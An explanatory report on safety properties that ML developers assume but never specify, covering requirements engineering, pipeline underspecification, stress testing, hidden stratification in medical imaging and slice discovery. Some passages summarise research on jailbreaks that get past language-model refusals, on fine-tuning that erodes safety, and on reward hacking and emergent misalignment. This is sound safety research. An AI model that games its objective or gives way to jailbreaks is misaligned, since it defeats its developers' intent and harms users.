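# Safety properties that machine learning developers assume but do not specify, and how the gaps are found

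## Requirements, specifications and unstated assumptions

An automatic braking system monitors the road ahead of a car and applies the brakes when a pedestrian is in the way. Developers, buyers and pedestrians all want the car to avoid hitting people. Whether it does depends on many conditions involving the weather, the camera, the road surface and the software, and developers usually write down only some of them. Such omissions are especially likely in systems that rely on machine learning, because their behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. An assumed property is one that developers expect a system to have but have not written down as a requirement with a test. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system must do, provides the terms for describing these omissions.

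*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reduces the braking system to two components. The pedestrian detector is a machine learning model that takes camera images and returns the pedestrians it finds, each with a confidence level. The braking controller is ordinary deterministic code that applies the brakes once the detector reports a pedestrian within a set safety threshold.

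A requirement (R) is a condition that people want to hold in the world once the system is in use, for example that the car does not hit pedestrians. A specification (S) states what the system itself must do to bring that about, for example apply the brakes fully within half a second of the camera image showing a pedestrian 25 metres ahead or nearer. A domain assumption (D) is something developers assume is true of the environment, for example that a pedestrian is visible to the camera from at least 25 metres away. The software cannot act on R directly, because it only receives images and sends a brake signal, and has no control over the pedestrian, the fog or the tyres. S can therefore concern only images and signals, while R concerns cars and people, so D has to connect the two.

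The computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out this relation in the 1990s, most fully in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). Zave recalls that the two of them felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood some very basic matters better, among them what it means to refine a requirement. In the notation that Bennaceur and colleagues use, the relation is:

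D, S ⊨ R

The symbol ⊨ stands for entailment, so R is true whenever D and S are both true. The entailment does not guarantee R when D is false.

Suppose that the car travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and that its brakes slow it by 7 metres per second every second. The car covers 6.9 metres in the half-second before the brakes act and another 13.8 metres while stopping (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration), for a total of 20.7 metres. If the pedestrian is visible from 25 metres, the car stops with about four metres to spare. If fog cuts visibility to 15 metres, the brakes still act half a second after the pedestrian appears in the image, which satisfies S, but by then only 8.1 metres remain and the car hits the pedestrian at about 32 km/h. In thicker fog the pedestrian may never appear in the image, and S holds trivially because its condition is never met. An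 engineer who checked the software against S would find no fault in either case.

Bennaceur and colleagues write such a case as D′, S ⊭ R, meaning that under different but still possible conditions D′, the same specification S no longer ensures the requirement R. To demonstrate REAL, their framework for revising requirements after failures, they ran the braking example in a driving simulator and varied the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of crossing. The car failed to brake properly in some scenarios with small children, with people crossing from left to right, and with bad weather. They took the extreme fog as a sign that developers had defined the domain assumptions too loosely. The left-to-right crossings are harder to explain this way, because developers could not reasonably exclude them from the conditions of use.

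### When nobody writes the specification

An engineer could write the specification of the braking controller on a page, but no one can list, pixel by pixel, which images contain a pedestrian. To build the detector, developers instead collect images, label the pedestrians in them and use a training procedure to find the rule. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs agree well with the labels. Most of S is therefore never written down, and the set of examples is the nearest thing to it. Much of D is also implicit in the examples. If nearly all the photographs show adults in daylight, the developers have in effect assumed, intentionally or not, that pedestrians will be adults in daylight.

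Developers usually check a trained model with a held-out test, which uses data set aside at random from the same source as the training data. This test shows whether the model has done more than memorise its examples. It is a weak check for other purposes because whatever is missing from the training data is generally missing from the test data too, and because a training process may be able to produce many models that have equal held-out scores but behave differently elsewhere (pipeline underspecification). A stress test uses inputs chosen to check one expected behaviour that the held-out test does not check, for example images of children at dusk.

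*Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard order of work as data curation, model creation, training, testing and deployment. Developers mostly repeat the creation and training steps to improve the score, and treat the dataset as fixed. Often a good score is the only requirement. In one of the paper's examples, from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used a common collection of children's chest scans as the healthy comparison group for Covid-19 patients. The resulting models learned to distinguish adults from children instead of detecting Covid-19. Testing on held-out scans from the same data could not have exposed the mistake, because the shortcut also works on those scans.

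Accurate models can also break rules that people take for granted. Giunchiglia and colleagues tested six current detection models on ROAD-R, a set of 22 annotated driving videos with 243 logical rules about which labels may go together. For instance, a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. The models, trained in the standard way, broke at least one rule in at least 89% of their predictions at every confidence threshold tested. Some of the human annotations in the training data also broke the rules.

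In their medical example, Giunchiglia and colleagues used records from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to train separate models to predict a patient's risk of developing diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. A patient's risk over ten years cannot be lower than the same patient's risk over five, so they checked whether the predicted risk ever fell as the period grew longer. It fell for around 20% of patients with logistic regression and random forests, two older and simpler methods, and for over 99% with neural networks and XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. Random forests had the fewest violations but also the lowest score on the usual measure of accuracy at five years, so choosing a model by that score would not have protected a developer against the fault. The researchers concede that the direct harm here is probably small. But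 the missing rule would have been easy to write in one sentence, and checking it needs no new data.

Developers first train a language model, which generates text, on a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, so that it follows instructions or suits a particular trade. Fine-tuning usually also trains the model to refuse certain requests, such as one for help in building a weapon. The refusal rate is the share of a given set of requests that a model declines. It means little unless the tester reports it separately for harmful and harmless requests, since a model that declined everything would score perfectly on the harmful ones. When they release a model, many developers publish a system card, a document that describes the model, the tests they ran on it and the risks they found. For outsiders, it is often the main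 evidence of which expected properties a developer stated and tested.

### Four kinds of gap

A property that people care about can be lost at several points between when someone first expects it and the decision to release the system. The ordering below is this report's own, not an established taxonomy.

- Nobody has stated the property. No document mentions that the detector must recognise children as reliably as adults.
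- Developers have stated the property but have no test for it. The design document calls for reliable detection of children, and the team owns no images of children to measure it with.
- Developers have a test, but its result cannot block release. The team finds that the detector misses many children and ships on the planned date anyway.
- Developers test the property in conditions unlike those of use. The detector finds every child on a sunny test track, and the cars go on sale in a rainy city.

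A property is assumed, in the strict sense, if it has no statement or no test. If a test exists but the release doesn't depend on its result, developers have evidence but can disregard it. They lack a release condition, which is a test result that the model must reach before anyone may deploy it. Testing in the wrong conditions doesn't show that the property holds in use, because the team has shown that R holds under D, but customers drive under D′. A test also needs a test oracle, a rule for deciding whether an observed output passes or fails. Computing an average score is therefore only a measurement, not a test, if the team hasn't decided what score is too low.

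A missing requirement is also different from a badly written objective, which is the quantity that training pushes up or down. If developers train a whole self-driving car in a simulator and score it only on collisions per hour, a car that never leaves its parking space earns a perfect score, and training may well find that solution. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking, meaning that the system satisfies the objective as written but defeats its purpose. Training on photographs of adults does not reward the detector for overlooking children. It leaves performance on children more or less to chance, so two detectors from the same process may differ. Further training on a bad objective tends to make things worse until somebody rewrites it, whereas fixing a missing requirement starts with somebody noticing that the property matters and that no one has checked it. The distinction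 is not perfectly sharp, since one could say that the parked car exploits the omission of a requirement that passengers arrive.

### What practitioners report

*A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides the broadest evidence on how working projects handle requirements. It pools 50 interview and survey studies from a search that covered 2010 to 2022. The 43 studies with participant counts drew on 4,758 practitioners (947 interviews and 3,811 survey responses), and the other seven gave no count. Nahar and colleagues extracted 520 passages about difficulties, grouped them by theme and counted how many papers mentioned each theme.

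In 17 of the 50 papers, practitioners complained that customers, managers and even team members had unrealistic expectations, and some of these people wanted a system with no false positives. Vague requirements were another theme, also in 17 papers. Customers want a better business, and practitioners struggle to turn that into a performance measure for a model. Seven papers mentioned regulatory requirements, such as a duty to remove people from the training data when they withdraw consent.

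In 19 papers, practitioners found models hard to test and debug because they lacked a specification. Only one other theme appeared in as many papers. No one expects a model to be right every time, so somebody has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable and of what kind, and practitioners found this difficult. Nine papers reported a lack of standard ways to assess qualities such as fairness, security and safety. Some practitioners waited for customers to complain before they looked into fairness. Others assumed that models would have such qualities, "blindly expecting the algorithms to inherently provide qualities like security against attacks", as Nahar and colleagues put it.

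These figures count papers, not people or projects, so they don't show that a third of all projects have vague goals. A paper may not mention a difficulty because the researchers didn't ask about it. Nahar and colleagues also didn't compare these projects with ordinary software projects, where customers also ask for things that can't be built. Their search ended in 2022, before most of today's products built on language models existed. *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2023), an international survey, found that project leaders and data scientists do most of the requirements work. They record requirements mainly in interactive notebooks, the files in which data scientists write and run their code, which customers and safety reviewers are unlikely to read.

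More recent studies are smaller but have similar findings. *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (Abdelkader, Abdelrazek et al., 2025) reports a survey of 30 people with experience of such systems, who picked their five main problems in production from a list. Nineteen chose silent failure, in which a model returns a wrong answer and raises no error. Asked how they find out that a model is malfunctioning, 19 named user feedback and 16 named monitoring tools. This was a convenience sample, and 85 people had agreed to take part, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, when a team learns of a failure from its users, it often had no test that would have caught it earlier.

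For products built on language models, the evidence comes mainly from interviews. Twelve participants in *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) said that they begin evaluation with informal "vibe checks", and one called them irreplaceable. Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, interviewed 36 practitioners who build AI agents, in which a language model uses software tools to pursue a goal for a user. Much of what these teams require stays implicit. One practitioner spoke of a requirement that is "always both stated and unstated, that the model must work well". Teams commonly build a first version, observe what it does and only then discover what they should have asked for. One team reviewed its failure cases and added a requirement against unfounded confidence, and the product manager delayed the release. On a small project with a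 narrow scope, however, another practitioner found that the simple specification written at the start was nearly right.

Interviews depend on what people remember and choose to tell. In *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026) also examined the files of one project, which built a classifier to sort citizens' proposals by theme on Brazil's national participation platform. The platform holds over 60,000 proposals. From 43 documents covering 15 months, the researchers reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria. The project team had explicitly written down only 38 of these (40%), even though an entry in an issue or a meeting note was enough to count. Six interviews then revealed 21 more, which lowers the share to about a third.

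The team's records were least complete on how to judge the result. It had recorded 13 of 21 functional requirements (what the software should do), but only 6 of 22 criteria for evaluating it and none of the 17 for deciding whether the project had been worthwhile. One participant expected "a high hit rate" and admitted that nobody had defined what that would be. The team computed technical metrics but had not agreed on a threshold for failure. The team also developed the classifier on laboratory machines with graphics processors and learned during integration that the production environment had none.

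This is only one public-sector project, and a misfiled proposal does less harm than a road accident, so a team that builds braking systems may well keep better records. The first author worked on the project as an engineer and analysed the documents alone. This gave the study access to files that outsiders rarely see, but it also created a risk of bias. To limit that risk, the researchers asked participants to correct the reconstruction and had a second author review the interview coding. Ferreira and colleagues also found no substantive discussion of whether the classifier worked equally well for different groups of citizens or different ways of writing a proposal, an omission that the count of 95 cannot reflect.

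## Why models with equal test scores differ on untested properties

Two pedestrian detectors trained on the same photographs with the same code will usually get nearly the same held-out score, but one may be much better than the other at finding children at dusk. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) gave a general explanation of such differences in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* and looked for them in image recognition, medicine and language processing. The paper first appeared as a preprint in November 2020, and its models are old by today's standards.

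Their explanation is pipeline underspecification, and by a pipeline they mean the whole procedure of training and validating a model. (A prompt can be underspecified too, when its writer leaves requirements out, but that happens after training and is a separate problem.)

### Predictive risk and the set F*

A model is a function f that takes an input x and returns a prediction f(x). A loss function ℓ gives a number for how wrong the prediction is when the right answer is y, for example 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The model's predictive risk is its average loss over the population P from which the training data came:

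R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

The E stands for the expected value, or average. Nobody can compute the risk exactly, because P includes cases that nobody has collected, so developers estimate it with a held-out test. With the 0-or-1 loss, a risk of 0.05 means an accuracy of 95%.

Let F be the set of all models that the pipeline could return. A neural network has millions or billions of parameters, and a great many settings of them give almost the same risk. F* is the set of models whose risk lies within a small margin ε of the lowest one:

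F* = {f in F : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε}

The margin ε is a difference too small for the test to detect or for the team to care about. A held-out test can separate the models in F* from bad ones, but it cannot rank the models within F*. If some models in F* detect children at dusk and others do not, the test score gives a developer no reason to choose the ones that do.

Which model from F* training produces depends on the random seed, a number that controls the starting parameter values and the order of the training examples. Hardware can matter as well. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), a summary for a wider audience, describes underspecification as the gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. A standard pipeline enforces accuracy on held-out data. Whether the model has any other property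 can depend on the seed or the hardware, so the choice from F* is arbitrary with respect to that property. Training methods still favour some solutions over others, so a pipeline may produce models with the same unwanted property every time.

### A toy case with two thermometers

Suppose that a model estimates a patient's temperature y from two thermometers, x1 and x2. Throughout the training data both thermometers are right, so x1 = x2 = y. The model takes a weighted average of the two readings:

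a·x1 + (1 − a)·x2 = a·y + (1 − a)·y = y

Every value of a gives perfect predictions, so they all have zero risk and belong to F*. Testing on held-out data from the same source cannot distinguish them.

After the hospital installs the system, the second thermometer comes loose and reads 0, while the first still works. The prediction falls to a·x1, which is too low by (1 − a)·x1. For a patient at 38 °C, the model with a = 1 still predicts 38 °C, the model with a = 0.5 predicts 19 °C, and the model with a = 0 predicts 0 °C.

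The seed determines a by setting the starting weights. Training starts from two random weights, w1 for the first thermometer and w2 for the second, and changes them step by step to reduce the squared error. Because the two inputs are identical, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference d = w1 − w2 stays constant. Training stops when the weights add up to 1, so the final value of w1 is a = (1 + d)/2. A run that starts from 0.3 and −0.1 has d = 0.4 and ends at a = 0.7, with an error of 11.4 degrees once the second thermometer fails. A run that starts from −0.2 and 0.4 has d = −0.6 and ends at a = 0.2, with an error of 30.4 degrees. Training on more patients would not remove this difference, because each patient would still have two equal readings.

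Developers often add weight decay, a rule that pulls all weights slightly towards zero. Here it would bring every run to about a = 0.5, whatever the seed, so the models would all agree and all be wrong by 19 degrees. Comparing seeds can therefore reveal that the pipeline does not determine a property, but it cannot prove that the models have that property, even when they all agree. Adding records in which the second thermometer reads 0 does help, because only a = 1 predicts those correctly.

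D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the best-scoring model has to rely on a misleading feature. Suppose the first thermometer is off by up to a degree in the training data and the second is exact. The lowest risk is then at a = 0, so every well-trained model will use the second thermometer alone and fail when it comes loose. The Covid-19 models that learned to tell adults from children were probably structural failures, because age separated the two groups of scans almost perfectly and a model that relied on signs of disease would have scored lower. In a structural failure, meeting the requirement lowers the held-out score, so developers have to change the data or the objective. When a pipeline is underspecified, F* already contains a model that meets the requirement with no real loss of accuracy, and developers need only a test that identifies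 it.

### Three types of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues use three types of stress test to distinguish the models in F*, including stratified and shifted tests. A stratified test scores the model separately on each group in the test data, for example on detecting children and on detecting adults. It needs no new images, only a label for each person's group, which often nobody has recorded. A shifted test scores the model on data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as photographs from another camera or the old photographs with artificial fog added.

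In a contrastive test, the tester changes one thing about an input and checks whether the output responds as it should. For example, a model that detects a pedestrian should still do so when the pedestrian's coat is a different colour. The tester does not always need to know the correct output for either input, but does need a rule for how the output may change, called the test oracle.

### Fifty image classifiers

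In each experiment, D'Amour and colleagues run a pipeline many times, changing only the random seed. They confirm that the held-out scores stay nearly equal, then apply stress tests. If the results of a stress test vary much more than the held-out scores, the pipeline does not determine the property being tested.

In their largest image experiment, D'Amour and Heller trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On strongly pixelated versions, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about 22 times as large. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would differ by about half a point on ordinary photographs and nearly 11 points on pixelated ones. A copy's result on one kind of corruption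 was also a poor predictor of its result on another. D'Amour and Heller report a similar pattern for a much larger model pretrained on 300 million images, where only the random seed for the final fine-tuning varied, so more data did not remove the effect.

Some of the variation between seeds is luck. A test set is finite, and two models of equal quality will make different mistakes on it. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, worked out how to subtract this luck. If a model's mistakes on different images are independent, chance alone gives its accuracy a variance of

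(1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

where n is the number of test images and εᵢ is the share of training runs that get image i wrong. Only variance beyond this amount points to real differences between models. Jordan trained a small classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The luckiest and unluckiest runs differed by 1.4 points on the test set, and the standard deviation was about 0.15 points. Almost all of it was luck: he estimated the standard deviation of the true accuracy at 0.033 points. This supports the first half of the argument about F*, since models from a standard pipeline are in fact equal on the population they were trained for, and do not merely look equal.

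Jordan also trained 1,000 models on ImageNet using ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50. The real standard deviation was 0.034 points on the ordinary test set and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which shows drawings of the same categories. Real differences therefore appear when the data shift, but they are small, and Jordan did not know their cause. The other exception he found was the larger version of BERT, a language model. When he fine-tuned it on one task, training was so unstable that even the true held-out accuracy varied by about two points between runs, and models that differ this much do not all belong to F*.

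The same formula limits how much of the variation in the pixelation experiment could be due to chance. No product εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) can exceed 0.25, and the ImageNet test set has 50,000 images, so independent mistakes could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.22 points. D'Amour and colleagues measured 2.4 points, more than ten times as much.

### Ten retinal models and ten skin models

The medical results are weaker because they come from only ten models. D'Amour and colleagues trained these models to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina, again changing only the seed. They then tested them on photographs from a camera type that was missing from the training data. The models' scores varied more on these photographs than one would expect from the standard validation. This is a good stress test because clinics routinely buy new cameras. But if the scores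 follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the one measured from ten models.

They trained another ten models to recognise common skin conditions and scored them separately for patients of different skin types. Overall accuracy was stable across seeds. Accuracy within skin types varied more, but most of the extra variation is consistent with sampling noise. By Jordan's formula, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 5 points in a group of 100 patients. The skin-type labels are another source of error, since trained laypeople estimated them from old photographs. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the seed determines which patients a model fails. The overall score could not have ruled this out, and a developer would need many more patients in the smaller groups to find out.

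D'Amour and colleagues used hospital records to build models that predict acute kidney injury. They found that models from different runs varied in how much they relied on signs of the patient's physical state and on operational signals, which reflect how the hospital works. Two such models can do equally well in the hospital that supplied the data, but one may get much worse when that hospital changes its routines.

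### Shortcuts in BERT

Language researchers had seen the pattern a year before the preprint. BERT, which Google released in 2018, was then the usual starting point for language tasks, and developers fine-tuned it for each task. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers then tested them on pairs of sentences in which the subject and object change places. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks for shared words will judge that it does. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

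These copies seem to have learned different methods. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts that later researchers sorted the 100 models by their performance on sentence pairs with many shared words. One group made some use of grammar, while the other treated a sentence much like a bag of words. The two groups' parameters also lay in separate regions, with higher training loss between them. But even the best copy was right on only two-thirds of the swapped sentences, where guessing would be right on half. F* may well contain a model that reliably distinguishes subject from object, but none of the 100 models drawn from it did.

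D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each result 20 times, which gave 100 models per task. Their contrastive tests changed the gender in sentences that mentioned an occupation. The seed affected how much a model relied on associations between gender and occupation, such as between women and nursing, to resolve pronouns. Relying less on these associations does not in itself raise a model's ordinary test score.

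### Repeated training of larger language models

Since 2025 several groups have repeated such experiments with models that generate text. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled 50 complete pretraining runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was about the same across seeds of a given size, apart from two runs in which training had become unstable. Agreement between seeds, measured with Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for identical answers), settled at only about 0.5, so models with equal scores got different questions right. Part of this disagreement reflects guessing rather than differences in what the models learned, because models this weak must often guess.

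Van der Wal and colleagues also measured gender bias and found large variation between seeds. They attributed this more to unreliable tests, with few or badly written items, than to real differences in bias. The BERT results on gender call for similar caution, because a poor stress test can produce different scores for models that are alike.

Increasing model size may reduce some of the differences. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained from different seeds. The models converge early in training, then diverge, and later slowly converge again. Larger models converge again faster, and the smallest never do. Models also agree more on frequent words than on rare ones. However, predicting ordinary text is close to what training rewards, and the question here is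 about behaviour that training does not reward. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three baseline models with 3 billion parameters differed by 0.5 points in their average on general tasks and by 1.6 points on a grammar test. This fits the older pattern, but three runs are too few to support a firm conclusion.

The most direct evidence on safety comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a harmful request past a model's refusals. Chang and colleagues started with 75 models of 1 billion parameters that other researchers had pretrained, using three different seeds for each of 25 data recipes (ways of selecting and filtering the pretraining text). They safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, which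 produced 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and an automatic judge decided which answers were refusals. The researchers then calculated correlations between pairs of models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

| What the two models share | Correlation of non-refusal rates, prompt by prompt | A prompt that nearly always breaks one model also nearly always breaks the other |
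|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Only the data recipe | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

When two models came from the same pretraining run, the same attack template, out of 91, worked best on both in 67% of pairs. This fell to 27% for models from different runs on the same data, and changing the data as well lowered it only a little further. The data recipe does, however, account for about half of the variation in how many attacks succeed in total. The pretraining run accounts for about a third and the order of the safety examples for the rest, all with wide margins of error.

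Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice on their own hardware, using the original seed. The starting parameters and the order of the data were identical, so the runs differed only in tiny details of how the processors carried out the calculations. The resulting models correlated with each other and with the original at 0.844 on average, compared with 0.814 for models trained on the same data with different seeds. A developer who records the seed therefore cannot count on a second run producing the same refusals.

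The effect is real but easy to overstate. With a correlation of 0.811, two runs still share about two thirds of the variance in which prompts break them. The tenth of prompts that broke one model most often broke a model from another run on the same data only about 7% less often. The automatic judge also missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, which a check of its labels lowered to 28%. When two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, they still found a higher correlation within a run than between runs, but with a wide margin of error. The finding is an example of pipeline underspecification only if runs on the same data also do about equally well on ordinary tests, as nearly all of van der Wal and colleagues' runs did. Models with 1 billion parameters are also far smaller than the ones companies now sell.

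The random seed used in fine-tuning also matters. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each of their models five times on the same data with different seeds and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each resulting model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the share was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Part of that gap may arise because the models pick each word partly at random. If each answer independently had a probability in this range of fulfilling the request, five measurements of one unchanged model would typically span four or five percentage points.

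A team that tests two models once each could easily mistake randomness in the answers for a difference between the models. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured this randomness in models that did not change. Answers flipped between refusal and compliance at an average rate of 19.4% at temperature 1.0, a common setting for how freely a model varies its wording, and 7.8% at temperature 0. Judging each prompt by a single answer gave the wrong verdict for 7.6% of the prompts.

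Some unwanted properties do not depend on the training run. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports such experiments, including one on a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The misbehaviour mostly grew as the training loss fell, and different learning schedules did not lead to clearly different solutions. This looks more like structural failure. If training rewards the bad advice, another run will not help, and the developer has to change the data.

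### Choosing among models with equal scores

D'Amour and Heller propose writing down a set of stress tests for every pipeline whose models will be used in practice, then improving the results with methods such as more varied training data. They expect developers to revise the tests repeatedly, since both the requirements and the world change. Medicine has an older version of this practice called external validation, in which researchers test a model on patients from somewhere else. Guidelines for medical studies have long recommended reporting it.

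Training many models and keeping the one with the best ordinary test score gains almost nothing in a stable pipeline. In Jordan's experiment, the runs in the top quarter on one half of the test set were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. Choosing by a stress test can work, because differences between models on it can be real. But the chosen model is only sure to be better on the tested property, and there was no good model to choose among McCoy's 100 copies.

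Cost also limits the method. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project in which ten models with 7 billion parameters took about 15,000 hours of processor time each, and commercial models are much larger. A company that can afford only one full pretraining run cannot measure how much its model's refusals depend on that particular run. It can test the exact model it is about to release, sampling several answers per prompt, and repeat all the tests after the next pretraining run, even if the data and code are the same.

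## Failures that an average score hides

A pedestrian detector that scores 92.75% on a held-out test may seem to work about equally well for everyone. Many quite different detectors could get that score, however, because overall accuracy is the sum of each group's share of the test cases times the accuracy within that group:

A = p₁·a₁ + p₂·a₂ + …

Suppose that adults make up 95% of the cases and the detector finds 95% of them, while children make up 5% and it finds only half:

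0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.9025 + 0.025 = 0.9275

If the detector found children as reliably as adults, the average would be 95%. Missing every second child therefore costs only 2.25 points.

An average score guarantees little about small groups. If the average accuracy is A, a group that makes up a share p of the test cases must have an accuracy of at least 1 − (1 − A)/p. This bound is zero or negative when p is no larger than the overall error rate. With an average of 92.75%, the detector could therefore fail on every member of any one group that makes up less than 7.25% of the cases, and with an average of 99%, it could do so for a group below 1%. The average also depends on the mix of groups in the test set, which may differ from the mix where the detector is used. Near a school where 30% of pedestrians are children, the same detector's accuracy falls to 81.5%.

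A stratified test can expose the gap, but only if it includes enough children. A test set of 1,000 images would contain about 50 children, so the detector's measured accuracy on them would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

### Unlabelled groups in medical images

Medical datasets often have one label for conditions that look different and carry different risks. A model may do much worse on some of these conditions, which the data don't label separately. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) called this hidden stratification and looked for it in three collections of X-rays.

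Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, and colleagues examined an existing hip fracture model with an AUC of 0.994. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Oakden-Rayner labelled the fractures by location and appearance, a method called schema completion. The model found 98.1% of all 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical ones (in the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. About seven of the about 12 fractures it missed were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the cases.

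The second collection, MURA, contains limb X-rays that doctors labeled only as normal or abnormal. A model trained on these labels had an overall AUC of 0.91, but its AUC was 0.98 for images showing metal hardware and 0.76 for those showing degenerative joint disease. Poor labels probably contributed to the lower score, since only 60% of the images with degenerative disease were labeled abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that this gap matters much to patients, because degenerative disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding.

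Oakden-Rayner and colleagues were more worried by their results on collapsed lungs (pneumothorax). The images came from CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. They used error auditing, in which a person examines the model's mistakes for patterns. A radiologist noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the model missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors usually insert to treat the condition. Oakden-Rayner then labelled every case of collapsed lung in the test set by whether a drain was present, and 80% had one. The model's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model's positive predictions were right 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% of the time in the group without.

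The drain is a shortcut, much as the patient's age was in the Covid-19 scans. A collapsed lung with a drain is already being treated and is usually benign, while an untreated one can kill. The model therefore does worst on the patients who most need a warning, and the overall score of 0.87 hides this because most of the collapsed lungs in the test set had been treated. One radiologist labeled the groups, and the models are old, but the gap is too large to blame on a few disputed images.

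Both methods depend on people, who may leave an important group off the list or overlook a rare pattern during an audit. Hospitals also record some attributes much more readily than others. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), clinically relevant failures do not always match the metadata developers have, such as age or sex. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* describes evaluation on subsets as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, but a developer can report only on subsets that the records identify.

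### How automated slice discovery works

A slice is a group of inputs that share some characteristic. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as one on which the model's average loss exceeds its average loss on the whole population by more than a chosen margin. Slice discovery methods search for such slices without a list of candidates. They need labelled data that the model has not trained on, because a deep network fits its training data so closely that it makes few errors there.

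The search starts by turning each input into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar inputs lie close together. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took these numbers from inside the diagnostic model. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) instead used separate models such as CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. CLIP embeds phrases in the same space as images, which later helps in describing the groups.

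Next, an algorithm clusters the embeddings. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, and compared the clusters' error rates. Among images of collapsed lungs, drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error cluster, so the method found the pattern without drain labels. On MURA, it did not separate out the images showing hardware or those showing degenerative disease.

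Domino looks for groups that are alike in both appearance and error. Its clustering also takes account of the true labels and the model's predictions. A simplified version that later researchers used leaves out the true labels and scores how well an image fits group j as

P(S = j) · P(z | S = j) · P(ŷ | S = j)^γ

The first factor is the size of the group, the second is how typical the image's embedding z is of the group, and the third is how typical the model's prediction ŷ is of the group. The exponent γ sets the weight of the prediction. If γ is zero, images are grouped only by how alike they look, and if it is very large, only by the model's prediction.

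The third step is to describe each group in words, which Domino does by comparing the group's embedding with those of many candidate phrases and picking the closest. In one of the paper's examples, a bird detector also reports birds in pictures of empty sky, because most of its training pictures of birds included sky. A useful description of this group would be "sky without birds". The last step is to collect new images that fit the description and measure the model's accuracy on them.

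Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases built from photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings, where they already knew which group the model did poorly on. In some cases, a subclass was rare in the training data. In others, the label was correlated with something irrelevant, or one subclass had many wrong labels. Domino found the known group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced the group's exact name in 35%. If Domino finds no such group in a developer's model, that is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

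### Why a discovered group may be spurious

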